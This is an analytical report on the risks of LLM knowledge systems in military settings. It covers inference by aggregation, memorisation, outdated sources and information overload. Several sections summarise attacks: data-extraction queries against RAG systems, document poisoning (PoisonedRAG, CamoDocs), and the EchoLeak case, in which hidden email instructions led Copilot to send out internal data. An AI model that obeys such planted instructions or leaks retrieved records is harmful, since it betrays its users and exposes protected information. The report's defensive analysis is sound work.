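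## How secrets leak through combination and inference

Access rules control which records a person may open, but not what she can infer by combining them. A secret can therefore leak even when every access check works correctly.

### Three harmless records

Suppose a navy wants to keep secret the date three frigates will leave for a distant sea. The fuel depot has an order to fill their tanks on 12 May, and ships usually sail within two weeks of taking on a full load. The personnel office has cancelled the crews' leave from 17 May. The port office has promised the frigates' berths to visiting ships from the evening of 19 May. From the fuel order alone, an observer could estimate the departure date to within about two weeks. Adding the cancelled leave and the berth bookings narrows it to 17–19 May.

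Each record has an ordinary explanation when read alone. Ships refuel regularly, commanders may cancel leave for an inspection, and a port may clear a berth for dredging. All three records are unclassified, and a supply clerk is allowed to read them all. The software normally gives an answer the highest label among its sources, so it would label a sailing date inferred from these records Unclassified.

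Before such systems existed, the clerk would have needed to know about three databases, get an account on each and notice that the entries concerned the same ships. The effort this took protected the ships' departure date, although nobody had planned it as a safeguard. With a knowledge system, she types, "What is changing at the naval base in May?" The search finds all three records, and the LLM may add that the frigates appear to be leaving between 17 and 19 May. She was not trying to find out the date, and she may well paste the summary into an email to a contractor.

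Aggregated data has exposed armed forces before, without an LLM. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, noticed that a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan. One soldier's run revealed little, but many runs around the same patch of empty desert showed where a base was. There seems to be no public case of a military LLM revealing a deployment in this way, so the risk is a prediction based on how the software works.

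### The rule on classification by compilation

In the United States, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an "additional association or relationship" that meets the normal standard for classification and that no single item reveals. The frigates' sailing date would qualify. The Department of Defense's manual *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) adds that items classified at one level can move to a higher level when combined. The decision belongs to an original classification authority, a senior official authorised in writing to classify information for the first time. That official records it in a classification guide, which other staff use to label their documents.

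The manual instructs officials not to classify a collection just because it is large, unless they can explain the damage that disclosure would do. The executive order also says that information should stay unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. These limits are sensible, since otherwise almost any large database would become secret. But they also mean that an index of a million unclassified records gets no extra protection until somebody identifies what a particular combination reveals.

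It is very hard to identify in advance which combinations will reveal a secret, because even 1,000 records contain about 166 million possible groups of three. Officials have to review their classification guides at least every five years, but an index may take in new records every hour. Critics of the compilation rule argue that if three records together reveal a secret, at least one of them was already sensitive and should have had its own label. In the frigate example, that might mean classifying the berth bookings, which would prevent the port's civilian staff from planning the use of the quay.

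Alternatively, a second model could compare each draft answer with the classification guides and propose a label before the user sees the answer. Suppose one answer in 1,000 reveals a secret combination, and the model catches 95 per cent of these but also flags 2 per cent of harmless answers. Out of 100,000 answers, it would catch 95 secrets, miss five and raise 1,998 false alarms. Reviewers would have to read about 22 flagged answers to find one secret.

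A checker that reads one answer at a time also misses secrets that a user could infer by combining answers about fuel on Monday, leave on Tuesday and berths on Wednesday. To detect this, the system must keep a history of what each user has learned, and that history is itself a sensitive compilation. The checker also needs descriptions of the secrets it must detect, so it may have to run on a more secure network than the one used by the people receiving the answers.

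It is also unclear who is responsible for an automatic label. The executive order requires people who mark summaries of classified material to carry over the original markings, list their sources and identify themselves. Under that rule, the software can propose a label, but the person who puts the summary into a document is presumably still responsible for the label.

### Prompts and uploads as a new store of secrets

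Users also add sensitive text to the system themselves. A staff officer who asks a chatbot to tidy up a deployment schedule discloses both the schedule and the fact that it is being revised. *Marine Corps Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise Generative AI Platform* (Smith, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil accepts uploaded documents, answers questions from them and keeps chat histories. One user's history can therefore bring together material from several offices. If the two million people in Graham's weekly count uploaded one document each, the platform would receive two million documents in a week.

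DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) reported that, just over a week after the launch, the Pentagon had banned uploading personal data but had released no comprehensive guide or formal training. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already told everyone in the department to build GenAI.mil into their work immediately. Service members asked where their queries went, who could see them and whether companies would train models on them. Tyler Saltsman, a former Army officer whose firm also builds AI for the military, warned that people paste in planning details and internal emails to get better answers. He has a commercial interest, and neither he nor the officials quoted pointed to an actual leak, but his description is believable because more context usually improves an answer.

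The services issued firmer rules in January 2026. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* approved GenAI.mil for controlled unclassified information, and Smith reports that the order barred classified, health and personally identifiable information. *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a Navy memo of 28 January also banned health and personal information and gave all commands until 30 April to move to the platform. The Marine Corps also gave notice, in *Communicating the Release of USMC Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, that it would monitor the use of such tools under its policies for government information systems.

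These rules are harder to follow than they look. Personnel files are controlled unclassified information, which the platform accepts, but they also contain a lot of personal data, which it does not accept. People told DefenseScoop that they were using GenAI.mil for awards packages and performance reviews, which are hard to write without naming someone. The bans also apply to types of data, so none of them would block the frigates' fuel order, a leave notice without names or the berth bookings.

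The companies' promises cover a different risk. OpenAI says that data on GenAI.mil stays within the government environment and that the company does not use it to train or improve its public or commercial models. If OpenAI keeps this promise, a Marine's prompt should not turn up in a civilian's ChatGPT answer. But this is the company's own summary, and the contract does not appear to be public. The summary does not specify how long prompts are kept or whether the department could train its own model on them.

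Deleting a conversation may not remove the information in it, because copies can remain in backups, search indexes and logs. Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force general who directs cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, said of information entered into the wrong system that "it's not like you can back away and wipe it clean" (*Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

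*Artificial Intelligence at your fingertips* (2025), from Canada's Department of National Defence, approves Microsoft's Copilot for unclassified data only and describes public tools such as ChatGPT as insecure for defence work. It warns that hostile readers could combine details that look insignificant. In its video, a Captain Smith pastes a draft about troop deployments into a public chatbot to correct the grammar, and weeks later a journalist publishes strangely similar details.

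Captain Smith's story is a training scenario, and the guidance cites no real case behind it. It could happen only if the provider kept her text and trained on it, the model memorised it, and the journalist got the model to reproduce it. A break-in at the provider would be a more direct way to get the text. The advice is still sound, because the armed forces cannot control what happens to the text once she has pasted it.

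### Models that repeat what they learned

An LLM learns to predict text, and sometimes the best way to predict a passage is to memorise it. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and checked 1,800 promising samples against its training data. They found 604 memorised passages, some with names and contact details. Two years later, Carlini and others recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT for about $200. Other research found that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise passages that appear many times in their training data. A standing order that staff have copied into hundreds of documents is therefore at greater risk than a note filed once.

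These leaks came from commercial models, and there seems to be no public report of a military model repeating a restricted record to the wrong person. However, a model that a headquarters trained on its own files could leak in the same way. Training blends the records into billions of numerical weights that carry no classification labels, so software cannot check whether a user is allowed to see a particular fact stored in them. Reliably removing a single record may require retraining the model without it.

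A separate model for each classification level solves part of this problem, since a model that has never processed Secret text cannot repeat it. The organisation then has to buy hardware for several models and repeat every test and update for each one. Users on the unclassified network also lose whatever the model might have learned from better records. Separate models, like separate networks, do not enforce need to know within a level. Leaving restricted records out of training and retrieving them through RAG is often safer, because the system can then check permission for each record.

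Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit on what a model can reveal about any one record. Let M be a randomised process, such as training a model and asking it a question. Let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ in a single record, and let S be any set of possible outputs. The process is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

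The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the presence of one record can change the probability of an output, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. With δ = 0, the probability can rise by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 148 at ε = 5. Suppose a model trained without a certain report would name a certain village in 0.1 per cent of its answers. Adding the report could raise that to at most 0.11 per cent at ε = 0.1, and an outsider would learn almost nothing. At ε = 5 the limit is 14.8 per cent, and an outsider could learn a great deal. A supplier's claim that its model is "differentially private" therefore means little without the value of ε.

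Engineers usually achieve the guarantee by capping each record's influence during training and adding random noise. The noise makes the model worse, particularly on rare facts, which are often what an intelligence analyst wants. Google trained its VaultGemma model this way with ε of at most 2 and released it in 2025. Google says such methods produced models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

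The guarantee also weakens when several records contain the same secret. With δ = 0, the limit for a group of k records is e^(kε). If 40 messages mention the frigates' sailing date and the model has ε = 0.1 for each message, the limit for the date is e⁴, or about 55. Differential privacy works well for statistics about large groups, such as average readiness across a hundred units, but poorly for document search, because a good answer about a regulation has to depend heavily on that regulation.

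### Questions that expose a record

A user can also extract information from a RAG system by questioning it. Xu and colleagues distinguish three aims: testing whether a known record is in the collection (membership inference), extracting a chosen record, and recovering as much unknown content as possible. Of the 64 attack studies they reviewed, 16 dealt mainly with private knowledge.

Membership inference can leak a secret because the existence of a record can itself be secret. If a system answers "I cannot discuss that file" about one interpreter and "I have no information" about another, it has probably revealed which of them works for an intelligence service. The system should give the same reply in both cases. Filtering records by the user's permissions before the search helps considerably, since a record that is never searched should not affect the answer.

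*External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested bulk recovery of records on 16 systems, built from four LLMs, two collections of records and two levels of defence. Each collection held 1,000 records, either emails from the company Enron or medical conversations. The attacker was an ordinary user who could only ask questions and knew neither the files nor the model. The attack software wrote questions that steered the search towards new records and got the model to repeat them. A record counted as extracted only if the copy was nearly word for word.

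Even when the models had instructions not to disclose the records, the attack used about 300 questions per system to recover 34 per cent of the medical collection from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 49 per cent from DeepSeek-V3, with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini in between. Older attacks recovered at most 18 per cent under the same conditions, and often nothing. When He and colleagues disconnected the collection, the attack recovered none of it, so the text came from retrieval, not the models' training.

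All four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The collections were also tiny. In an archive of a million records, 300 questions could expose at most 3,000, or 0.3 per cent, because the systems retrieved only ten records per question. More importantly, the test systems had no access rules for individual users, so the study measures how easily users can extract text that the software has already given the model. With a correct permission filter, the same attack would recover only records the user is already allowed to read, though that would still help a leaker like Jack Teixeira.

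Working products have also leaked data. He and colleagues cite researchers who extracted stored text from 25 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users build with their own files, by asking each one at most two questions. Another team found exposed files in 618 of 1,331 custom GPTs, including a bank's internal audit records. The military edition of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil also offers custom GPTs, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). No leak from them is publicly known, and outsiders cannot reach the platform. But anyone who builds one and shares it with colleagues would be wise to assume that those colleagues can read every file in it.

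Screening has worked poorly so far. He et al. tried a detector for malicious prompts, which missed the attacks tailored to two of the four models and flagged 96 per cent of the complex but harmless prompts they tested. Software that compared answers with the retrieved records also failed, because the attacker could ask for the text in a slightly disguised form.

Summarising the records before passing them to the model stopped word-for-word copying completely, but much of the meaning survived, so a secret such as a date or a name could still leak. The summaries also made ordinary answers worse. In a comparison judged by another LLM, answers based on summaries won only about 20 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would have meant no difference.

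Query limits slow bulk copying. At 30 questions a day, the 300-question attack would take ten days, which gives security staff a better chance to notice it in the logs. But an analyst with a report due may need more than 30 questions in a morning, and attackers can split their questions across several accounts. A limit also does not protect against aggregation, since the supply clerk learned the frigates' sailing date from a single question.

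## How outdated, false or planted material becomes a confident answer

Correct access rules do not guarantee that an answer is true. The logistics officer who wants to borrow two generators may have every right to read the stock return and the lending regulation and still get a wrong answer, which will usually look just like a correct one.

### From the record to the screen

Some errors are in the source material before she types her question. Suppose the stock return lists six generators at the neighbouring brigade, but two broke down on Tuesday and nobody has updated the return. The search finds the right record and the LLM reports it accurately. She reads that six generators are available, and if she opens the link beside the answer, she sees the same figure in the return.

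Sometimes a colleague has recorded the correction in a system that the software does not search. The brigade's workshop may have entered both breakdowns in its maintenance database within the hour, but the answer on her screen is still six. This error is hard for the organisation to notice because the workshop's data are right and the stock return isn't due for an update until Friday.

Sometimes the right text is in the index but the search misses it. A lending regulation might have an annex that forbids loans from units on short notice to deploy. If the model doesn't receive the annex, it writes from the general rule alone. The user sees a complete paragraph with a link to a genuine regulation that is still in force, and nothing on the screen shows that the annex was left out.

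Superseded doctrine can rank above the current version in search results. Headquarters often amend a regulation with a short notice, such as "in paragraph 12, for 'brigade' read 'division'". The notice hardly resembles a user's question about generators, while the old paragraph on generators resembles it closely, so a search by similarity puts the old paragraph first. Old versions also tend to remain in many folders. If the software passes on five passages and four are copies of the old paragraph, the user sees four sources that agree.

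The model can then drop a condition when it shortens the text. For example, a rule that a brigade may lend generators "provided that its field hospital keeps a reserve" becomes a statement that the brigade may lend generators. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B stated findings more broadly than the original text in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. The study covered scientific papers rather than regulations, but the meaning of both depends heavily on qualifications.

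Planning software can miss a condition in much the same way. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports on a 2025 experiment called DASH-2, in which software matched weapons to targets. The software proposed ten options in about eight seconds, while human operators needed 16 minutes for three. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said some of the ten were not viable, giving the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor that the software had proposed without accounting for cloud. He gave no error rate, and he partly blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks.

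Finally, the model may hallucinate a detail, such as a form number or a 30-day limit on loans. The sentence containing it has the same tone as the rest of the answer and may even have a link beside it.

If the officer opens the cited source and reads it carefully, she can catch an invented detail or a dropped condition, because the source and the answer will differ. She will usually miss an error in the source itself. The source then supports the answer, and checking it may leave her more confident than before.

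### How the errors combine

Suppose that a record is current with probability 0.95, that the search finds it with probability 0.90, and that the model summarises it faithfully with probability 0.95. If the errors are independent, the probability that all three hold is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81.

Nearly one answer in five therefore has at least one fault, although no single step fails more than one time in ten. If a planner relies on ten such answers, the chance that all ten are free of faults is about 12 per cent.

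In practice the errors are often related. A regulation that changed last month is more likely to be out of date in the index, and its current text is harder to find because the search can return older copies instead. With the same three averages, the overall figure could be as low as 80 per cent if no two errors affect the same answer, or as high as 90 per cent if every outdated record and bad summary falls on a question where the search has already failed.

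So the relation between the errors has a modest effect on the average but a large effect on which questions the system answers wrongly. For recently amended rules, the three probabilities might be 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90, which multiply to 38 per cent, while answers about settled rules remain excellent. A user who has had fifty good answers about settled rules has learned very little about how the system will handle a new one.

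Shared records also make errors repeat. If two officers telephone different clerks, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of hearing an outdated figure, both will hear one only 0.25 per cent of the time. If both instead use a system that reads the same stock return, and that return is outdated 5 per cent of the time, both will get the outdated figure 5 per cent of the time, so their agreement is no evidence that the figure is right.

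### Measured error rates

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often one outdated document turns a model's correct answer into a wrong one. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and online platform policy where official guidance had reversed. They gave each model a genuine document containing the old guidance and counted only the questions it had answered correctly without any documents. With a neutral prompt, 30 per cent of a Llama model's correct answers became wrong, as did 37 per cent of a Qwen model's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66 and 75 per cent.

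Knowledge systems commonly include such an instruction to discourage the model from making things up, but these results suggest that it also makes the model much more likely to repeat an old rule. Newer models have the same weakness. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92 per cent of the questions correctly on its own, yet abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document. The rate of abandoned answers was lower for software questions, at 17 to 35 per cent even with the instruction to follow the document.

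The test deliberately gives the model an outdated document, so it measures the harm after a search has failed but not how often searches fail. If a search returned only the old version for one question in ten, and 37 per cent of the otherwise correct answers to those questions became wrong, the system would lose about 4 per cent of its correct answers overall.

In *RAGalyst*, Gao, Pham and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed breakdown of errors on military text. They generated 500 questions from US Army documents, had GPT-4o mini answer them using RAG, and used GPT-5 to classify the faults. In 11 per cent of cases the model failed to extract the answer from the text. In 5 per cent the right passage ranked too low, in 6.6 per cent the answer conflicted with the retrieved text, and in 2.6 per cent the model fabricated a fact. Some answers had several faults. The most common fault, at 58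 per cent, was giving more detail than the reference answer, which is often harmless.

These figures suggest that careless reading of documents is a bigger problem than invention, which gets most of the publicity. Error rates in real use could be lower, because GPT-4o mini is old and small, or higher, because every test question had an answer in the documents and real users often ask about things their archive does not cover. Gao and colleagues checked GPT-5's classifications by hand on only 30 answers across three subjects.

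They also found that supplying more text does not reliably help. A small Gemma model usually answered most accurately when the software gave it three to five passages. With fewer, the right passage was often missing, and with more, irrelevant text made the answers less accurate.

Other tests measure what models know about military subjects, apparently without retrieval. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) drew its questions from American doctrine and defence news. GPT-5 answered 92 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but scored only 73 out of 100 for correctness when it wrote its own answers. That score comes from another LLM's ratings of each answer, so it does not mean that 27 per cent of the answers were wrong. GPT-5 had also helped to filter the questions, which may have favoured it. Still, the gap is a good reason to distrust multiple-choice scores as a guide to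 written answers.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested AI models on military rules. The best models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, exceeded 93 per cent accuracy in most categories, while weaker ones mostly scored between 69 and 84 per cent. Even the stronger models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners, where an error could be much more serious than a wrong answer about generators.

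All three military tests mainly use American material or older models. The Australian prototype Didact is a partial exception, but its test had only 50 questions. There seems to be no published error rate for any model now on GenAI.mil when it answers questions from military documents, so users have to estimate reliability from tests of other systems.

### A targeting algorithm in changed conditions

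A system can also be confidently wrong because conditions differ from those in its training data. The best-known military example dates from 2021, before LLMs were in wide use. In Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program. Its developers first gave it data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from a slanting angle. They then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above.

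Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" after the change, although it rated its own confidence at 90 per cent. Some later accounts attribute the 90 per cent figure to the program's users, but Military Times also describes it as the program's own rating.

A recognition program calculates its confidence from how strongly an image matches patterns it has learned. Seen from above, a missile has a different outline and shadow, and several together may look like one larger object. The program could not detect that its training did not cover such views, so it applied the patterns it had learned and produced a high score. Simpson blamed the training data. More varied data would help, but armed forces have far fewer pictures of enemy missiles than car makers have of pedestrians.

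The case is old and Simpson gave no sample size, so it doesn't show how accurate current systems are. It is still a good reason to retest confidence scores whenever the sensor, the terrain or the enemy's equipment changes.

### Planted falsehoods

An enemy can exploit these weaknesses through data poisoning, which means planting false or manipulative material where a system will learn from it or retrieve it. In *PoisonedRAG*, an early study of such attacks on RAG first released in 2024, Wei Zou and colleagues planted five false texts for each target question in collections of millions of texts. The system gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90 per cent of the time.

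Those texts repeated the target question so that the search would find them, but the repetition also makes them easy to detect. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed that a simple filter for copied questions cut the success rate of *PoisonedRAG* and other older attacks to below 12 per cent. They then designed an attack that avoids copying the question and hides the false claim among ordinary text. Across several defences, it succeeded on average 62 per cent of the time against GPT-5.4 mini and 55 per cent against Claude Haiku 4.5.

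The attacker in this test needed no access to the model, but had to know the questions in advance and plant ten documents for each. Between one in 9,000 and one in 2,700 documents in the collection were planted. Even so small a share can be dangerous, because the model receives only the few highest-ranked passages, and most of those may be the attacker's. Both commercial models are small versions, and the questions were general knowledge, so the rates may differ for a larger model working from military records.

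How easily an enemy could plant documents depends on the collection. To plant one in an internal library of regulations, an attacker would need an insider or a stolen account. Intelligence systems are much more exposed because they collect foreign websites, intercepted messages and captured papers, some of which an enemy wrote to deceive. Human analysts have always faced this problem, but an LLM may merge a planted claim with reliable reports in one paragraph, leaving the reader unable to tell which part came from the enemy.

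Research on defences lags well behind research on attacks. Xu and colleagues counted 42 studies whose main attack was to poison the collection, and only four whose main defence was to protect it. Most defences act during or after the search. Many look for text that seems abnormal, so they are poorly suited to catching false material that is fluent and well placed.

### Instructions hidden in documents

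Prompt injection uses text that an AI system wrongly treats as an instruction. It is possible because an LLM receives the user's question, the system's rules and the retrieved passages as one stream of text, with no dependable boundary between instructions and reference material. For example, a planted report might contain an instruction to ignore other sources, and the user would see only the resulting answer.

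In June 2025 the firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot that its researchers had demonstrated. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the search could retrieve that email along with the company's own files, and Copilot could follow the instructions and send internal data to the outsider. The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

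On an air-gapped military network, stolen data would have no obvious route out, but hidden instructions could still distort an answer or misdirect an agent that has permission to send messages or change records. These instructions are somewhat easier to screen for than false facts, because an order to the model looks odd in a maintenance report, while a wrong number of generators looks normal. In tests by Jung and colleagues, a filter that used an LLM to inspect documents worked better against explicit instructions for this reason.

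### What the safeguards catch and miss

An expiry date removes or flags a record after a set time. This works well for an exercise order, which everyone knows will lapse, but many facts change without notice. If a fact changes at random, on average once every T days, the probability that its record is still true after t days is e^(−t/T). To keep that probability at or above 95 per cent, somebody must renew the record about every 0.05T days. That means every three months for a regulation that changes every five years, and every four hours or less for a generator that moves every three days. A single expiry period for a whole archive therefore suits very few of its records.

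Dates alone also do little to help the model. Ahmed and colleagues tested 50 old documents, changing only the date on which the model had to answer from before the guidance lapsed to after, and few answers changed. When the text stated explicitly when the guidance stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly changed its answer in all 50 cases, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less, which is a concern for units that run a compact model on a vehicle's computer.

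An issuing office would therefore do better to write the end date into the old regulation than to rely on the newer date of its replacement. Software that ranked newer documents higher reduced the errors by only 5 to 10 percentage points, and it needed accurate dates.

Source links help users catch invented claims and omitted conditions, provided that users open them. They do not show whether the source is still correct, and a link to an outdated regulation opens in the same way as a link to the current one.

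Provenance records go further by storing who wrote a document, who approved it and which version the system used. They can expose an anonymous upload or a change made after approval, but not a mistake or a lie by someone authorised. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) tested software that limits searches to approved, current versions. On 30 questions designed to trigger outdated answers, the software passed 97 per cent, against 90 to 93 per cent for ordinary keyword search. The difference is one or two questions, and the lead author works for a firm in this business.

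In their other experiment, they repeated 50 identical searches in a collection of 1,060 documents, using a common fast method of searching by meaning. For 80 per cent of the questions, the set of documents retrieved varied between runs. An investigator who has no log and repeats a question after an incident may therefore see different evidence from what the original user saw.

Software can also compare records and flag contradictions. This would catch the broken generators if the software had access to both the stock return and the maintenance database. It would miss an error that every record shares, and it could not determine which of two conflicting records is right. After the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in which an outdated record played a part, some targeting experts suggested automatic comparison with public maps, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands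 of targets*. Software would flag anomalies for people to review.

Checking documents against the model's own knowledge is riskier. The TrustRAG defence removes suspicious clusters of documents and documents that conflict with what the model learned in training. Jung and colleagues tested it on questions about fictional events, which the model could answer only from the documents. With no attack under way, TrustRAG removed 91 per cent of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29 to 6 per cent. Military users often ask about events more recent than the model's training, so a filter like this could discard the reports they need.

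A system can refuse to answer when its search finds little relevant evidence, but this safeguard can fail when outdated or planted documents make the evidence look plentiful. *HoH* (2025), a test with more than 96,000 questions, found that models given outdated text were very prone to confident wrong answers. Refusals can also make a system look more secure than it is, since a system that refused every question would have an attack success rate of zero. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a study of British building regulations, warns that a zero rate does not prove that a system detects attacks unless the tester also reports refusals.

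A curated collection keeps out much of the bad material. An unnamed defence official told DefenseScoop in December 2025 that earlier military chatbots relied on collections that units chose for their own purposes, while Google's tool on GenAI.mil appeared to draw on stored web pages by default. The official called this "catastrophic for accuracy" and said that users could switch the setting off but had no training telling them to. The criticism is justified for work that needs verified sources, but it is too sweeping for many office tasks, where the web is probably a reasonable source. Google did not answer detailed questions about the criticism.

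Curation takes continuous work, because the rules in a neglected collection gradually go out of date. A curated collection also leaves out whatever the curator did not think of. Major General Luke Cropsey of the Air Force favours a related approach, limiting the tasks themselves. He argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that when a use is narrow, operators have a good sense of what the result should look like and can check it. This is convincing for an experienced planner reviewing a familiar kind of schedule, but much less so for the logistics officer, who asked the system about the generators because she did not know the answer.

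## Information overload when output exceeds what people can check

Information overload occurs when material arrives faster than people can assess it, and their decisions get worse as a result. An experienced planner can check one schedule of a familiar kind, but not with fifty more waiting. Overload depends on how much people have to assess in the time available, rather than on how much is stored. Four radio messages in ten seconds may be too many for a pilot who is landing, while a million archived files do not overload an officer who never has to open them. A practical test is to remove some of the material and see whether decisions improve.

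### When more information makes decisions worse

Volume, interruptions and irrelevant material could each overload the logistics officer who is looking for two generators. The system might give her 200 useful pages when she has only an hour to read them. Interruptions can overload her with far less text, because each alert about a late convoy makes her stop and then find her place again. Irrelevant material hides what she needs, as when she receives 40 stock returns and only two mention generators. More staff would help with the volume but not much with the interruptions, and a better search would mainly remove the irrelevant stock returns.

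Extra information can make a decision worse in practice, even though in theory the person could ignore it. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (2013) explains that a computer can easily show one more reading, but people process information mostly one item at a time, so each reading takes time from the others. The paper cites experiments from 1961 in which people worked faster once researchers had filtered out irrelevant information.

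Researchers often draw the relationship between information and decision accuracy as an inverted U, with accuracy rising as information grows and then, past some point, falling. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of AI support for industrial tasks, adds that complex or poor-quality data make overload worse. In the studies that *Data in context* (2021) summarises, overloaded people ignored or misused information, took longer and felt less sure of their decisions, and some avoided deciding at all.

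The evidence for the curve is weaker than it looks. *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) traces the curve to work by Jacob Jacoby and colleagues in 1974 on how shoppers choose products. Edward Russo reanalysed their data that same year and concluded that more information had helped. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments on having too many options and found an average effect close to zero. A later meta-analysis by Alexander Chernev and colleagues suggests that results vary so much partly because people who know what they want, as experts often do, cope better with many options. A weapons officer with 20 years' experience may therefore manage a list that would overwhelm a new officer.

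Military experiments are fewer, but their findings on speed and interruptions are fairly consistent. The Canadian Army is giving soldiers a battle management system that carries text as well as speech. In *Cognitive Load and Situation Awareness for Soldiers* (2019), soldiers received tactical messages quickly or slowly, as text or speech, and sent situation reports to a higher command. A related experiment, published under the same main title, found that faster messages increased the workload of tactical decision-makers and lowered their situation awareness, or understanding of what was happening. Spoken messages also increased workload but produced better awareness than text, so a heavier workload does not always mean lower awareness.

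*Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants* reports a similar effect from interruptions. Operators scored 70.5 on a standard awareness test when abnormal information appeared about once a minute, and 81.25 when it appeared about once every five minutes. That gap is larger than the one between beginners and skilled operators, who scored 71.5 and 79.25. The New York Times report *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (Shanker and Richtel, 2011) describes US Army tests in which soldiers operating a tank while watching remote video often failed to see targets right around them.

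*Effects of Information Availability on Command-and-Control Decision Making* (Marusich, 2016) reports two experiments, conducted for the US Army Research Laboratory, that used a simulated command task. More information did not improve participants' performance, even though all of it was relevant, and in the second experiment it also lowered their ratings of their own situation awareness.

It is therefore reasonable to expect that faster messages and more frequent alerts will make decisions worse, and that extra material will often not help. Nobody seems to have published the point at which decisions start to get worse for users of Maven or NGC2, and that point probably differs between a quiet office and a moving vehicle.

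### A queue of recommendations

Suppose eight reviewers each work ten hours a day checking a targeting system's recommendations. Together they have 4,800 minutes. If the system sends them 600 recommendations, they can spend eight minutes on each. But suppose a proper check takes 30 minutes, because the reviewer has to open the imagery, find out how old it is and consult a second source. The team can then check 160 recommendations properly, and the other 440 must wait or go forward without a proper check. The load on the team is

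load = (arrivals × checking time) / available time = (600 × 30) / 4,800 = 3.75.

At a load of 1, the team has exactly enough time. At 3.75 it needs nearly four times as many hours as it has.

A faster recommender usually makes this worse because it produces more recommendations. The formula includes the number of arrivals but not the time the software takes to produce each recommendation. If a new version sends 1,200 recommendations a day, the load rises to 7.5 and the time available to check each one falls from eight minutes to four. The new version would reduce the load only if it also shortened the check, perhaps by showing dated images of the site side by side.

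Even a load below 1 can be too high, since work arrives unevenly. In a standard queueing model with one reviewer, random arrivals and checks of varying length, the average wait before a check begins is

wait = checking time × load / (1 − load).

With 30-minute checks, the wait is half an hour at a load of 0.5 and four and a half hours at 0.9, by which time a mobile missile launcher may well have moved. Having several reviewers share one queue shortens the wait, but it still rises steeply as the load approaches 1.

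Errors can also add to the workload. *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams* (2016) models a headquarters that sends commands to units in the field and measures its workload as requests for decisions per unit of time. Wrong commands cause problems in the field, which lead to more requests. If one decision in ten is wrong and each wrong decision leads to two new requests, the total workload is 1.25 times what it would be without errors (1 / (1 − 0.1 × 2)). If haste pushes the error rate up to three in ten, the multiple rises to 2.5. Cutting back on checks to save time may therefore leave a headquarters with less time.

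### When most alerts are false

Many of the alerts in a review queue may be false, even when the detector is good. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real threats. It flags 95 per cent of the real threats (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95 per cent of the harmless objects (its specificity). It therefore flags 95 real threats and 495 of the 9,900 harmless objects. Reviewers receive 590 alerts, of which only 95, or 16 per cent, are real.

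A supplier could truthfully describe this detector as 95 per cent accurate, but how far a reviewer can trust an alert also depends on how rare the threats are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 objects were threats, 68 per cent of its alerts would be real. If only ten were threats, about 2 per cent would be. Software that performed well in an exercise full of enemy vehicles could therefore produce almost nothing but false alarms on a quiet border.

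People who receive mostly false alarms tend to respond late or stop responding, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals. In 2014 Barbara Drew and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, counted more than 2.5 million monitor alarms in five intensive care units over 31 days. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they examined, 89 per cent were false. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital and reported in 2015 that the nurses responded more slowly when there had been more unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours.

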